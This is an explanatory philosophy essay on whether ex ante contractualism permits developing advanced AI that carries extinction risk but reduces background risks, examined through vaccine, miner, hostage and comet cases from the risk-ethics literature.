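# Ex Ante Contractualism and Extinction Risks That Fall on Everyone Together

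## Contractualism, risk and the argument for netting

Ex ante contractualism is a view in moral philosophy about when one person may expose others to danger. It holds that a risk is permissible if whoever imposes it can justify it to each exposed person individually by pointing to that person's prospect, meaning the outcomes the choice may bring them and the probability of each, as they stand before anyone knows how things turn out. Philosophers have mostly worked the view out on ordinary hazards such as vaccines, road traffic and aircraft flying over farmland, but it also applies to the risk of extinction. Suppose advanced AI carries some chance of killing everyone but would also make people less likely to die in a pandemic or a nuclear war. May a developer impose a chance of extinction on everyone if doing so lowers each person's overall chance of dying?

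Someone who simply adds up expected deaths will accept a risk whenever taking it lowers the total. Contractualism heavily restricts this kind of adding up, and on some readings it has trouble permitting any risky activity at all. So it is a little surprising that one version of contractualism seems to reach the same conclusion.

### Scanlon's test

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed contractualism, mainly in his 1998 book *What We Owe to Each Other*. On his account, an act is wrong if every principle that would permit it could reasonably be rejected by someone affected. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*, these people know their own circumstances and want to be able to justify themselves to one another. They do not bargain for advantage, or choose from behind a veil of ignorance as people do in John Rawls's theory of justice.

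A person has a complaint against a principle if she stands to lose under it compared with some alternative, and the more she stands to lose, the stronger her complaint. But she cannot reasonably reject the principle if every alternative would put a much greater burden on someone else. Suikkanen (2019), in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, counts this rule, the Greater Burden Principle, among the essential parts of Scanlon's theory. The procedure is then roughly to find the strongest complaint that any one person has against each option, and to choose the option whose strongest complaint is weakest.

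Curran's *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People* distinguishes two limits on complaints. First, people may object only to what a principle does to them, so nobody can complain that a policy lowers the world's total welfare or distributes it badly. Second, complaints must be compared one against one. This second limit, called the individualist restriction, bars aggregation, which is adding up different people's complaints so that many small ones can outweigh a large one. If an agent can either spare a hundred people a headache or save another person's life, she must compare the death with each headache separately, and the complaint about the death is stronger each time.

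The reason for the bar is what Rawls called the separateness of persons. A patient who puts up with an hour at the dentist to avoid a month of toothache gets the benefit herself, but when a society makes one person suffer for the comfort of the rest, the benefit goes to other people. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (Steuwer, 2021) states the objection that utilitarianism seems to treat everyone's benefits and burdens as though they belonged to one entity.

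In Scanlon's best-known example, Jones has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station. He is getting extremely painful electric shocks, and the only way to free him is to cut the signal for about fifteen minutes during a World Cup match that millions are watching. If we add the viewers' complaints together, enough of them will outweigh Jones's, and we should leave him where he is. If we instead compare the complaints one by one, we should clearly free him, because missing fifteen minutes of the match is far less bad for any viewer than the shocks are for Jones.

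In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, Scanlon (2025) calls it a mistake to have ruled out aggregation altogether. Rescue cases were one problem for the ban. If five swimmers are on one rock, one is on another, and there is time to reach only one rock, strict one-against-one comparison yields a tie, although leaving the five to drown seems plainly wrong. He now holds that the lone swimmer must weigh the reasons of everyone on the other rock, not just the strongest. Equal reasons balance each other one for one, and the remaining reasons decide. He still requires each reason for rejecting a principle to belong to a single person.

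Jones's claim still prevails, but for a different reason. No one has to take a stranger's momentary enjoyment into account when a man is in great pain, so there is nothing relevant to add up. Scanlon admits that he has no general account of when a reason is relevant. The revision changes less for extinction risk than one might expect, because aggregation matters when people's complaints conflict, and the case for building AI rests on the claim that they do not.

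### Prospects and outcomes

None of this settles how strong a complaint about a *risk* is. Contractualists disagree about the standpoint from which to measure it. Ex ante contractualists compare people's prospects, and ex post contractualists look to the harms people will suffer in the outcomes. A coin toss of the kind Steuwer describes, with numbers added for illustration, brings out the gap:

A fair coin flip decides which of Ann and Ben gains 10 and which loses 4. Each expects to gain 3, so neither has a complaint ex ante, but one of them is certain to have lost 4 ex post.

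Curran defines a person's ex ante complaint against a policy as her expected well-being without it minus her expected well-being with it. Her expected well-being is the sum of her well-being in each possible outcome, weighted by that outcome's probability. The ex post measure instead starts from the probability that someone will be harmed, whoever that is.

Ex post views differ on how to treat harms that are not certain. Sophia Reibetanz Moreau defends a version that counts the eventual victim's complaint only when we know there will be a victim. Steuwer replies that a coin can land on its edge. If nobody loses in that case, harm is no longer guaranteed, and the verdict on the toss reverses even though nothing morally important has changed. Steuwer proposes that ex post contractualists always count such complaints, but discount them by the improbability of the harm. This matters for AI because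 extinction is possible but not certain.

Scanlon initially took the ex post view, and his reason is still a good one. A rule might force a few people, picked at random, into painful and dangerous medical experiments. Because nearly everyone would benefit from the medicine and very few would be experimented on, the rule might improve everyone's prospects. It is then hard to see who could reject it ex ante. Suikkanen calls this the Problem of Ex Ante Rules, and it is a reason for caution about justifying AI by the odds.

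The ex post view has the opposite problem of forbidding too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Bob, who benefits all his life from living in a city with cars, until a driver who has done nothing wrong kills him while he is walking his dog. No inconvenience from a ban on driving would be as bad for anyone as an early death is for Bob. The ex post view therefore forbids driving, along with every other useful activity that is bound to kill somebody in a large enough population. On the ex ante view, though, the benefits Bob can almost count on may outweigh his small chance of dying. Most contractualists now take the ex ante view or some mixture of the two. According to Suikkanen, Scanlon himself endorsed the ex ante view in 2013. Johann Frick defended it in 2015, while Michael Otsuka and others still hold the ex post view.

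### The argument

Netting means subtracting the risk an action removes from the risk it adds, and judging the action by the difference. Applied to advanced AI, the argument runs:

1. A risk is permissible if no one has a stronger complaint against it than someone has against the alternative.
2. The measure of a complaint is the person's prospect, before anyone knows the outcome.
3. Building advanced AI adds one risk of extinction and removes part of the background risk, that is, the risk people face without it, including pandemics and nuclear war.
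4. The people who bear the added risk are the same people who bear the background risk.
5. For each of them, the total risk falls.

Therefore building it is permissible.

This argument is a reconstruction, and no single work seems to state all of it. The first two premises come from contractualist writing on risk, and the rest come from a separate debate about whether and when to build advanced AI.

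Premise 5 compares a person's risk of dying in a catastrophe with and without advanced AI. Here *b* is a person's chance of dying in a background catastrophe if nobody builds advanced AI, *b′* is that chance once AI has helped to reduce it, and *a* is the chance that AI itself kills everyone, all over the same period. If the dangers are independent, the total risk with AI is *a* + *b′* − *ab′*, and premise 5 holds when this is smaller than *b*. For illustration, if *b* is 4%, *b′* is 2% and *a* is 1%, the total drops from 4% to just under 3%.

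The argument is attractive because it seems to respect the separateness of persons. The developer asks nobody to suffer for the viewers. Each person trades a larger danger for a smaller one, as the patient does at the dentist. But contractualism adds very little here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that when everybody faces the same pattern of risks and benefits, ex ante justification threatens to collapse into utilitarianism in practice. That seems to happen when everyone shares a danger equally and we count only people now alive, because whatever improves each person's prospect also improves the sum.

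### Permission and duty

The conclusion is that a developer *may* build advanced AI, not that anyone must. Much of what contractualists have written on catastrophe, by contrast, concerns duties to prevent it. Rethink Priorities' *If contractualism, then AMF*, for instance, asks which causes a contractualist should put first. AMF is the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that funds bed nets.

Curran argues that claims to protection from remote catastrophes are extremely weak. In one of her cases, 100 million people each face a 0.005% risk of developing a fatal disease, and a cheap pill would remove that risk. Arthur already has the disease, and an expensive treatment would almost certainly cure him. There is only enough money for either the pills or Arthur's treatment. The pills would save 5,000 lives on average, but ex ante contractualism favors treating Arthur, because his near-certain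 death outweighs any one person's 0.005% risk.

This does not undermine netting, because premise 1 requires only that a weak claim can prevail over a weaker one. But a developer who accepts Curran's reasoning cannot claim a duty to build AI because of the lives it would save on average. If the same money could cure a few people in Arthur's position, they would have a stronger complaint than anyone whose risk of dying in a pandemic would have fallen slightly.

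A more awkward difficulty is that the two sides have different complaints. A person who objects to building AI complains that a developer is endangering her, while a person who objects to not building it complains that the developer is failing to protect her from dangers from other sources. On Curran's definition these are complaints of the same kind, since anyone who would be better off under another available option has a complaint. But many people think that a claim against being harmed is stronger than a claim to help. If they are right, removing a percentage point of risk does not cancel out adding one. The fall in risk in Premise 5 would then have to be large.

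### Where the premises are open to attack

Premise 1 may be open to objection, although it looks the least controversial. It compares complaints about a single choice, whereas Scanlon's test applies to principles that everyone would have to live under. Scanlon discusses a case of Derek Parfit's in which Grey could give White an organ. Grey would lose a few years of life, and White would gain many more. If we compare only the burdens in that one case, White has the stronger complaint. But Scanlon denies that Grey has to give up the organ, because people have reason to want secure possession of their organs however much a stranger might gain from them. An opponent of AI development could similarly accept that this particular gamble improves her odds but reject a principle that lets developers risk everyone's life whenever they judge the odds to be good.

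A principle also applies to every developer at once. Using the same illustrative figures, suppose that five developers each add an independent 1% chance of extinction, but the first already delivers all the protection against pandemics and war. The total risk is then about 6.8%, well above the original 4%, although the first project on its own would have passed. Scanlon points out more generally that small effects from many agents add up within one person's life, and a ban on aggregation across persons does not rule out adding them. Whether the benefits of AI would really arrive with the first system is an open question, but anyone arguing for netting needs to answer it.

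Two cases test other aspects of premise 1. A choice between one known victim and many people at small risk tests the one-against-one comparison, and a beneficial gamble that nobody agreed to tests whether the absence of a stronger complaint is enough to make an act permissible. The plainest test of premise 2 is a vaccine that will kill a few children, though no one knows which ones. Another is a catastrophe that kills either everyone or no one, so the deaths are not independent.

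Premises 3 and 5 depend on how the danger from AI itself compares with that from pandemics and nuclear war. Premise 5 must also hold *for each person*, which is doubtful if the old, the young and the sick stand to gain very different amounts. Nick Bostrom discusses this issue in a 2026 paper.

Premise 4 does not fit people like Jeb, an Amish farmer in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, who wants nothing from aviation and is killed on his land by debris from a passing aircraft. Jeb had a complaint even in advance, because he bore a risk without any benefit. The most promising reply is that he too gains from a general freedom to pursue one's own way of life, even where that puts small risks on others. It is unclear how far this reply extends beyond small risks. Premise 4 fits people not yet born even less well, because extinction would prevent them from existing, and the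 non-identity problem makes it hard to say that a choice leaves people worse off when they would not have existed without it.

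## A vaccine that will kill a few children, no one knows which

Contractualists who disagree about risk often test their views on a choice between two vaccines. The case comes from Frick's *Contractualism and social risk* (2015), and Suikkanen quotes it in full. A virus is certain to kill one million young children if nobody does anything. We can produce only one of two vaccines, and every child will receive it.

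Vaccine 1 is certain to save every child's life, but the virus will still paralyse one of each child's legs, leaving them all on crutches for life. Vaccine 2 gives each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of surviving unharmed. Otherwise it does nothing, and the virus kills the child. The outcomes are independent, so one child's death doesn't change another's chance of living. Frick calls the children who die the luckless children, and no one can tell in advance who they will be.

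Suikkanen finds it intuitive that we should produce Vaccine 2, because we already think it acceptable to immunise children against serious but non-fatal diseases when we know that side effects may kill a few of them. The two cases differ in a way that will matter for AI. A side effect kills a child who might otherwise have lived, whereas in Frick's case the virus kills the unlucky children, who would also have died without any vaccine.

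### One child, then a million

Frick also imagines a single child, Clara, who faces the same choice on her own. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, argues against Frick but supplies useful numbers for a choice like hers. Let a life in full health be worth 10 and death 0, and suppose that life with one paralysed leg is four-fifths as good as life in full health. The expected values for Clara are then:

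- Vaccine 1: 4/5 × 10 = 8
- Vaccine 2: (999/1,000 × 10) + (1/1,000 × 0) = 9.99

If we care only about Clara's interests, we should give her Vaccine 2. Rüger's figure of four-fifths is arbitrary, but the result hardly depends on it, because Vaccine 2 is the better bet unless a paralysed leg takes away less than a thousandth of the value of a healthy life.

With a million children, each child's prospect is the same as Clara's, but we can be much surer that there will be deaths. The expected number is 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000, and because the outcomes are independent, the actual number will very probably lie between about 900 and 1,100. The chance that all the children survive is (999/1,000)^1,000,000, which is less than 1 in 10^434, so we can treat it as zero.

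Ex ante, each child expects 9.99 from Vaccine 2 and 8 from Vaccine 1, so she has a complaint of 1.99 against Vaccine 1 and none against Vaccine 2. Ex post, a child killed by Vaccine 2 loses 8, because Vaccine 1 would have left her alive on crutches. A child left on crutches by Vaccine 1 loses only 2 compared with full health.

| Standpoint | Strongest complaint against Vaccine 1 | Strongest complaint against Vaccine 2 | Vaccine to produce |
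|---|---|---|---|
| Ex ante | 1.99 | none | Vaccine 2 |
| Ex post | 2 | 8 | Vaccine 1 |

The ex post verdict would be the same with one death as with a thousand, since further deaths don't make the strongest complaint any stronger. If we knew that Vaccine 2 would fail to save exactly one of the million children, an ex post contractualist would still have to reject it and leave the other 999,999 on crutches.

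### Why a death that someone will suffer might count in full

Sophia Reibetanz Moreau's example of an unexploded mine, which Suikkanen retells, shows the appeal of giving the luckless child's complaint its full weight, even though each child had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being luckless.

Just after a war, a hundred laborers are about to till a field that has a mine somewhere in it. One of them is certain to hit it, but they work far enough apart that it can injure only one. Only you can operate the mine-removal device. You are weak and the weather is bad, so you will certainly catch pneumonia if you go out. The laborer's injury would be ten times as bad as your pneumonia.

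If we discount each laborer's complaint by the odds, it comes to 1/100 × 10, or a tenth of yours, so you may stay in bed. That seems wrong. Reibetanz Moreau's explanation is that we already know there will be a victim. We just don't know who, and the victim's identity has no moral importance, so we have no reason to discount the complaint.

Frick calls the reasoning behind this the argument from certain loss. It was certain that someone would bear the burden, so whoever bears it can object to the full burden, however unlikely it was to fall on them. By the same reasoning, we know that some child will die if we choose Vaccine 2, so we should weigh a full death against a paralysed leg and choose Vaccine 1.

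The mine case is less damaging to the ex ante view than it first appears. Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, traces the bad result to when we ask for everyone's complaints. Your burden counts in full because you know what will happen to you, while the laborers' burden is discounted because they don't know what will happen to them. If we had asked everyone in the village before anyone knew who would be working in the field and who would have the device, a rule requiring the mine's removal would have improved everyone's prospects. The earlier we ask, though, the closer we get to Rawls's veil of ignorance, which Scanlon wanted to do without. The vaccine case doesn't have this imbalance in knowledge, since every child knows exactly as much as every other.

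### Aircraft and transmission towers

If the argument from certain loss applies to vaccines, it is hard to avoid applying it nearly everywhere. Philosophers including Elizabeth Ashford, Fried and Aaron James have raised this worry, with aviation and bridge building as standard examples. An ex post contractualist would have to ban flying for the same reason they would have to ban driving in the example of Bob and his dog. Fried uses John Broome's phrase "moral gridlock" for the result, in which virtually every action can be vetoed by someone.

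Scanlon anticipated this problem. He would cut off the World Cup broadcast to rescue Jones from the electric shocks, but he would also let a broadcaster build new transmission towers to improve reception, even though such a project will probably injure some workers as badly as Jones, provided the workers consent to the risk and the builders take adequate precautions. He distinguishes the cases by saying that the builders merely fail to prevent accidents, whereas people who leave Jones where he is withhold aid from someone who needs it.

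Fried suspects that we judge the two cases differently because we know that Jones is suffering but don't know which worker will fall. She argues that certainty is a poor basis for the distinction. Suppose a flu vaccine kills one person in a million and we give it to ten million people. We can say that each person runs a tiny risk or that we expect ten deaths, but both describe the same injections, and it would be strange if they were permissible under one description and wrong under the other. No single act is quite certain to harm, since even a loaded gun held to someone's head may misfire. Yet almost any act becomes statistically certain to kill once enough people do it. So the ex post test applies to nearly all conduct if statistical certainty is enough to trigger it, and to almost none if it isn't.

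Suikkanen gives a partial reply, drawing on James and Sune Holm's observation that activities such as aviation also save lives. A ban would therefore have its own victims, whose complaints about death would be just as strong. This helps defend bridges that ambulances cross, and perhaps aircraft that carry medicine, but not television towers. It doesn't help defend Vaccine 2 in Frick's example either, because the alternative, Vaccine 1, kills nobody. Anyone who wants to permit Vaccine 2 needs a reason to discount the unlucky child's death itself.

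### A million separate gambles

Suppose we give Clara Vaccine 2 and she dies. Frick thinks Clara has no complaint against our choice, because it was the best one for her given everything we knew and the one she would sensibly have made for herself.

Now suppose that a second child gets the same vaccine. Clara's odds stay the same, and so do her reasons for taking it. This is still true if a million children get it. The policy is a million of these gambles, and we can justify each one to the child who bears it by telling her that we did what was best for her. We can't say this to any child if we choose Vaccine 1. Frick concludes that producing Vaccine 2 is the only choice we can justify to everyone.

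Rüger calls the general rule behind this the ex ante Pareto principle. Under this principle, we should choose an option if it gives every person a higher expected utility than every other option does. He finds the argument seductive, but thinks contractualists should reject it because of what it implies when the victims are already determined but we don't know who they are.

Frick then turns the comparison against the argument from certain loss. A luckless child among the million had the same chances as Clara and the same outcome. If Clara has no complaint, the luckless child's complaint must be that if she had been spared, someone else would have died. This is a peculiar thing for an individual to complain about. Frick thinks it also brings back aggregation, because it pools the misfortunes of different children across different possible outcomes, even though it doesn't add up their deaths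 within one outcome. Contractualists are supposed to consider each person separately.

Frick also answers Scanlon's worry about drafting people at random for medical experiments. He proposes a "decomposition test": when a policy has several stages, the voluntary acts at each stage must be justifiable to each person at the time someone performs them. The experiments fail this test at the stage when a researcher has to hold down an unwilling subject, who by then has nothing to gain. The vaccine passes because, after the injections, nobody has to do anything further to the children it will kill.

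Fried discusses two cases from Frances Kamm that show the same contrast. A town may buy an ambulance and let it speed if this saves five patients for every pedestrian it kills. But according to Kamm, the town may not arrange in advance for the driver to keep going when a particular pedestrian is in the road, even if the five patients would die if he braked. Accepting the risk was in the pedestrian's interest earlier, but it no longer is when the ambulance is about to hit him.

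Fried objects that this gives too much importance to when we ask. The pedestrian is the same person before and after he learns his fate, and we need an argument for listening to him after rather than before. Frick's partial answer is that the driver acts at the later time and has to justify that act to someone. But Fried is right that this answer makes a great deal depend on when people happen to learn things.

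On Rüger's numbers, the single-child argument favours Vaccine 2 until the chance of death reaches one in five, so it would permit a vaccine that killed 190,000 of the million children. Presumably almost no parent would accept a 19% chance of losing a child to spare the child from needing crutches, so four-fifths seems much too low a value for life with a paralysed leg. The argument's verdict therefore depends on how accurately it weighs disability against death.

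### Foreseeing a death without knowing whose

Holm and Michael Otsuka have both defended the argument from certain loss against Frick. Its defenders can appeal to the independence of the children's outcomes. In the minefield, if one laborer is lucky, another must be unlucky. But if a child who died after the vaccination program had lived, all the other children would have fared exactly as they did, and there would have been one fewer death. So it is a mistake to suppose that her complaint depends on someone else dying in her place.

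An ex post contractualist can therefore give her a simpler complaint. She died, Vaccine 1 would have saved her, and we could foresee that some child would end up in her position. This complaint is about what happened to one person and doesn't seem to pool anything across possible outcomes.

But it makes Clara's case harder to deal with. If a complaint depends only on what happened to the person making it, then Clara has the same complaint when she dies. The ex post contractualist could accept this and say that our decision was sensible but turned out to wrong her. That is hard to believe when we chose the vaccine purely for her sake.

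Otsuka (2015), in *Risking life and limb*, distinguishes Clara's case from that of the million children by discounting complaints by the probability that *somebody* will be killed, rather than the probability that a particular child will be. When only Clara is at risk, that probability is 1 in 1,000 and her complaint almost disappears, but with a million children it is practically 1 and the complaint keeps nearly all its weight. Unlike Frick's argument, this accounts for the fact that a health minister who orders Vaccine 2 knows that children will die who could have lived, while a parent choosing for Clara has no such knowledge.

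This kind of discount causes trouble for groups of intermediate size. Suppose we apply it to Rüger's values, so that a death counts as 8 multiplied by the chance that at least one child dies, and a paralysed leg counts as 2. With 287 children, the chance of at least one death is just under 25%, and Vaccine 2 is permissible. With 288, the chance is just over 25%, and Vaccine 2 is wrong, even though the extra child doesn't change anyone's odds. A health ministry could also treat all million children in about 3,500 separate batches, each small enough for Vaccine 2 to be permissible, and end up with the same thousand deaths.

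One could block this move by insisting, as Scanlon does, that we judge general principles rather than single decisions. The principle would then cover all the batches together, but it would also cover every flight and every building site, which would bring back the gridlock. So Frick seems to have the stronger argument, at least where every child faces the same odds and the better vaccine is better for each of them. The foreseen deaths are a reason to look very hard for a safer vaccine, but it is less clear that they give any one child an objection to the best one available.

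### Generic reasons

In his original theory, set out in *What We Owe to Each Other*, Scanlon asks us to assess principles using "generic reasons", meaning the reasons that anyone in a certain position would have, whatever their particular tastes or circumstances. These fit quite well with the ex ante view, which James defended in a 2012 article, *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*. The relevant position can be that of a child about to receive a vaccine, and nobody in that position knows whether she is one of the children it will kill.

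On this reading, people killed by someone's recklessness can still have a complaint. A person killed by a badly maintained aircraft can object that the airline could have known that someone in her position would probably get hurt. She is the one wronged, but the airline's conduct is wrong because of what it could have known before takeoff.

Fried sees some support for the ex ante reading in Scanlon's 1998 book but rejects it. When Scanlon discusses dangerous activities, he considers objections from someone who *is* seriously injured, not someone who might be. Fried agrees with Ashford that Scanlon could not have switched to judging principles by people's prospects without abandoning his commitment to judge each principle by its actual effects on particular people. This is probably the correct reading of the book, but it matters less for the theory because Scanlon later accepted the ex ante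 view.

### Suikkanen's compromise

Suikkanen tries to reach Frick's verdict without discounting anyone's death. Under his "risk-acknowledging" ex post contractualism, people make their complaints after the outcome, at full strength, but they may also complain about the risks they had to live under.

He illustrates the second kind of complaint with an example from James Lenman, in which Jones (not the man in the transmitter room) plays Russian roulette on Smith. If the gun doesn't fire, Smith can't complain that Jones shot him, but he can complain that Jones endangered him. If it does fire, he has both complaints, and contractualists can add them together because they belong to the same person.

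For the vaccines, Suikkanen compares Ben, who would be unharmed under Vaccine 2, with Stephen, who would die:

- Ben's complaint against Vaccine 1 combines a paralysed leg with having lived under a certainty of paralysis.
- Stephen's complaint against Vaccine 2 combines his death with having lived under a 1 in 1,000 risk of death.

Death is much worse than a paralysed leg, but Suikkanen regards a certainty of paralysis as a much more serious risk than a tiny chance of death. If complaints about risk carry enough weight, Ben's total is greater than Stephen's, and we should produce Vaccine 2.

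But the weight has to be very large. On the values used above, Stephen's death counts as 8 and Ben's leg as 2, a gap of 6. Suppose that a complaint about risk is proportional to the expected loss, which is 2 for Ben and 0.008 for Stephen. To close the gap, we would have to multiply both by slightly more than three. Ben's complaint about the *risk* of paralysis would then be three times as strong as his complaint about the paralysis. That is hard to accept, especially since his paralysis is certain, so the complaint about risk seems to count the same burden twice. Suikkanen himself says that Smith's complaint about the danger might be much weaker than his complaint about dying.

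Other values would change the multiplier, and Suikkanen doesn't tie risk complaints to expected losses. He argues that some version of his view will give whatever verdicts we think are right in such cases, because we can adjust how strongly people may object to risks. He counts this flexibility as a strength, since it means that ex ante contractualists can't fault his view for giving the wrong verdicts. But someone who is unsure whether to permit a new danger gets little help from a theory that can be adjusted to permit or forbid it.

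### From the vaccine to netting

The most useful result for the argument that developers may build advanced AI is that a risk in each person's prior interest can be permissible even though it kills some of them. If Frick is right, someone who objects to AI has to show that her prospects are worse with it than without it. Objecting that AI might kill her isn't enough, just as it isn't enough for a child's parents to object that Vaccine 2 might fail. Rüger points out that Frick's probabilities describe our evidence, so the reasoning doesn't require a danger to be random the way a die roll is.

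Netting is easier to defend than the vaccine in one respect. It compares one chance of death with another, so we don't have to decide how much worse dying is than walking on crutches. Even the ex post contractualist can't reject it as quickly as she rejects Vaccine 2. Nobody dies under Vaccine 1, but if we don't build AI, many people might die in a pandemic that AI would have prevented, and their complaints would be as strong as anyone's.

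The AI case is harder in other respects. Vaccine 2 fails to save a child whom the virus was going to kill anyway, while AI would kill people who might otherwise have lived for decades. Fried's flu vaccine is a closer match, since it can kill people who would never have caught the flu. The expected-value reasoning still works for that vaccine, but the earlier doubt about weighing harm against help also applies.

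Frick's decomposition test also makes the permission provisional. A company builds an AI system through a long series of decisions, and the test requires each one to be justifiable to everyone when it is made. If the company discovers halfway through that the system is more dangerous than the catastrophes it would help prevent, the favorable odds at the start don't justify the next step.

Frick's argument works by dividing the vaccine policy into a separate gamble for each child. Whether another child lives or dies does not affect Clara's gamble. An AI system that kills either everyone or no one exposes the whole population to a single gamble, so it is not obvious that we can divide the risk in the same way.

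## One known victim against many people at small risk

Frick also describes Vaccine 3, which leaves 999,000 of the million children completely unharmed but does nothing for the other 1,000, who have an unusual genotype. The doctors know in advance exactly who these 1,000 are. Frick calls them the doomed children, to distinguish them from the luckless children who die under Vaccine 2.

Suppose we must choose between Vaccine 3 and Vaccine 1, the one that leaves every child on crutches. With the same values as before, a doomed child expects 8 from Vaccine 1 and nothing from Vaccine 3, so her complaint against Vaccine 3 is 8. No other child has a complaint of more than 2 against Vaccine 1. An ex ante contractualist must therefore choose Vaccine 1 over Vaccine 3, even though she preferred Vaccine 2 to Vaccine 1 and we expect a thousand deaths with either Vaccine 2 or Vaccine 3. Rüger notes that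 an ex post contractualist would probably be indifferent between Vaccines 2 and 3.

Frick thinks there is a real difference between Vaccine 2 and Vaccine 3. With Vaccine 2 "we know that someone will die", whereas with Vaccine 3 "there is someone whom we know will die". We could tell a child who dies under Vaccine 2 that it was her best bet, but we couldn't say this about Vaccine 3 to a child it dooms.

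### The trapped miner

In Frick's Miners case, saving one identified victim means forgoing a chance to prevent a larger number of expected deaths. A miner is stuck underground and will die unless we pay for a very expensive rescue. The same money would make the mine safer for the 100 people who will work there in future, cutting each one's risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1% and saving two lives on average.

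Frick would rescue the trapped miner. His argument starts with two people, one facing certain death and the other a risk that we could cut from 3% to 1%. Clearly we should help the first. Each of the 100 future workers has the same claim as the second person, and a contractualist can't add their claims together. If claims are proportional to the risk removed, the trapped miner's claim is fifty times as strong as anyone else's.

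Frick argues that knowing who will be harmed concentrates the risk. One person's chance of dying rises to nearly 1 while everyone else's falls to nearly 0, which makes the strongest complaint much stronger. This argument doesn't depend on sympathy for identifiable victims. Many people do care more about victims they can identify, but Rüger doubts that this has any moral relevance.

Frick admits that this can go too far. With 1,000 future workers, the safety measures would save twenty lives on average, yet no single worker's claim is stronger than before. He thinks that at some number we should let the trapped miner die, and that contractualists must appeal to other moral principles, such as a concern for general well-being, to explain why. Rüger finds this ad hoc. An ex post contractualist could appeal to the same concern and permit Vaccine 2 because a million children on crutches would be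 such a large loss of well-being.

The prevention paradox, named after Geoffrey Rose, is that saving the greater number and saving those most at risk both seem right but can conflict. In *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, John (2014) similarly concludes that ex ante contractualism matches our intuitions in many of these cases but can't supply a whole ethics of risk.

### Rüger's hostages

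Rüger's main objection is that the ex ante view aggregates covertly. He starts with a variant of Vaccine 3 in which we have tested all the children and found exactly 1,000 with the fatal genotype, but a computer failure means we can no longer match the results to the children. Each child's chance of survival is again 999 in 1,000, so an ex ante contractualist may now use the vaccine. Frick accepts something very similar, since he would allow the vaccine if a test to find the doomed children existed but cost too much.

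Suppose there are two such vaccines, each fatal for a different unknown thousand. We pick one at random, and then someone recovers the records for that vaccine only. On the ex ante view, we must then switch to the other one. Rüger objects that this amounts to a second lottery, which sacrifices one group of children instead of another just because we learned who was in the first group.

His other example makes the aggregation easier to see. A villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes, 25 of them made of extra-heavy glass and one of ordinary glass. You must choose where he shoots, and he will kill everyone if you refuse. If he shoots at the ordinary box, the hostage inside dies and the others are unharmed. If he shoots at the other 25, the bullets bounce off, but flying debris permanently disfigures the people inside and lowers their well-being from 10 to 9.5.

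If you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, any contractualist will tell you to save her. Her complaint about dying far outweighs a loss of half a point. But if the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is where, each hostage's expected well-being is:

- Shooting at the ordinary box: 25/26 × 10 ≈ 9.62
- Shooting at the other 25: (1/26 × 10) + (25/26 × 9.5) ≈ 9.52

The ex ante contractualist must therefore let the villain kill whoever is in the ordinary box. She would save that person if there were 19 people in the heavy boxes, but not if there were 21. Her verdict changes at 20, where the disfigurements, at half a point each, add up to one death, and a utilitarian's verdict would change at the same number.

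Frick calls this "counting the numbers without aggregating". He has a point, because a larger group does give each hostage a smaller chance of being in the ordinary box. Rüger replies that the number of hostages makes no difference to how badly any of them is hurt. He quotes C. S. Lewis's point that when two people in the same room have toothache, nobody feels twice the pain. The favorable odds also exist only because nobody knows who is in which box, and the person in the ordinary box was always going to be the one who died.

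Rüger's other objection is that Frick's argument for prioritizing identified people is unsound as a general defense. The argument favors the trapped miner because he has the strongest claim, not because we know who he is. When the boxes are opaque, all the hostages have equal claims, so the argument doesn't explain why seeing Zeta should change what we do. This objection seems right, although Frick could answer that he only needs identification to matter through its effect on people's prospects, not in itself. That answer is consistent, but it commits him to accepting the killing.

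Rüger also rejects Frick's claim that ex post contractualists must abandon the trapped miner. Two is only the *expected* number of lives saved by making the mine safer. The chance that it saves exactly two is about 27%, and the chance that it saves at least two is about 60%. Ex post contractualists can take these odds into account instead of acting as if two deaths were certain. Rüger cites Joe Horton's *Aggregation, Complaints, and Risk* (2017) for a similar account. Even if they do add up the workers' risks, he thinks this is less objectionable than what happens with the hostages, because having more workers in the mine makes it more likely that one of them will die, while no number of disfigurements makes anyone suffer a loss as bad as death.

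### A comet over America

Steuwer tries to keep the ex ante view while avoiding this kind of result. He uses a sequence of cases from Otsuka and adds one of his own.

In all of these cases, a comet is bringing a pathogen that will kill millions of people unless the government acts. If the government stops it one way, Bob Johnson, who lives in Florida, will lose a leg. The other way puts all forty million Californians at risk. In each case, as far as anyone can tell, a Californian's chance of dying is 1 in 40 million, and the expected number of deaths is one.

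| Case | Danger to Californians | Chance that anyone dies | Whom Steuwer's view protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dust | A dust cloud kills the one person with a certain genetic predisposition | 100% | The Californian |
| Wheel | A giant roulette wheel drops a ball on one person at random | 100% | Bob Johnson |
| Guns | Forty million guns, one aimed at each person, each fire with a probability of 1 in 40 million | 63% | Bob Johnson |
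| Gas | A gas turns toxic with a probability of 1 in 40 million and kills everyone | 1 in 40 million | Bob Johnson |

If we discount complaints in the usual ex ante way, we should save Bob's leg in every case, because people routinely accept a 1 in 40 million risk of death when they cross a road. Otsuka thinks we should spare the Californian in both Dust and Wheel. Steuwer agrees only about Dust. In Dust, the person with the predisposition already exists, and "the Californian with the genetic predisposition" refers to the same person whatever we do. Her risk is 100%, even though nobody knows her name. In Wheel, nobody is already bound to die, and before the wheel spins, "the Californian whom the ball will hit" doesn't pick out anyone.

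Steuwer's view, which he calls objective ex ante contractualism, measures people's prospects by the objective chances they face rather than by what we know about them. He illustrates the difference with a president who apologizes in advance to the victim. In Dust, the president is speaking to one person, even if she doesn't know who it is. In Wheel, there is no such person yet, so she can't justify her decision to the victim as a separate individual. Steuwer adds that no Californian could have put her own safety first in Wheel. She would have to call an ambulance to save Bob's leg, even if there were a tiny chance that the ambulance would skid and kill her.

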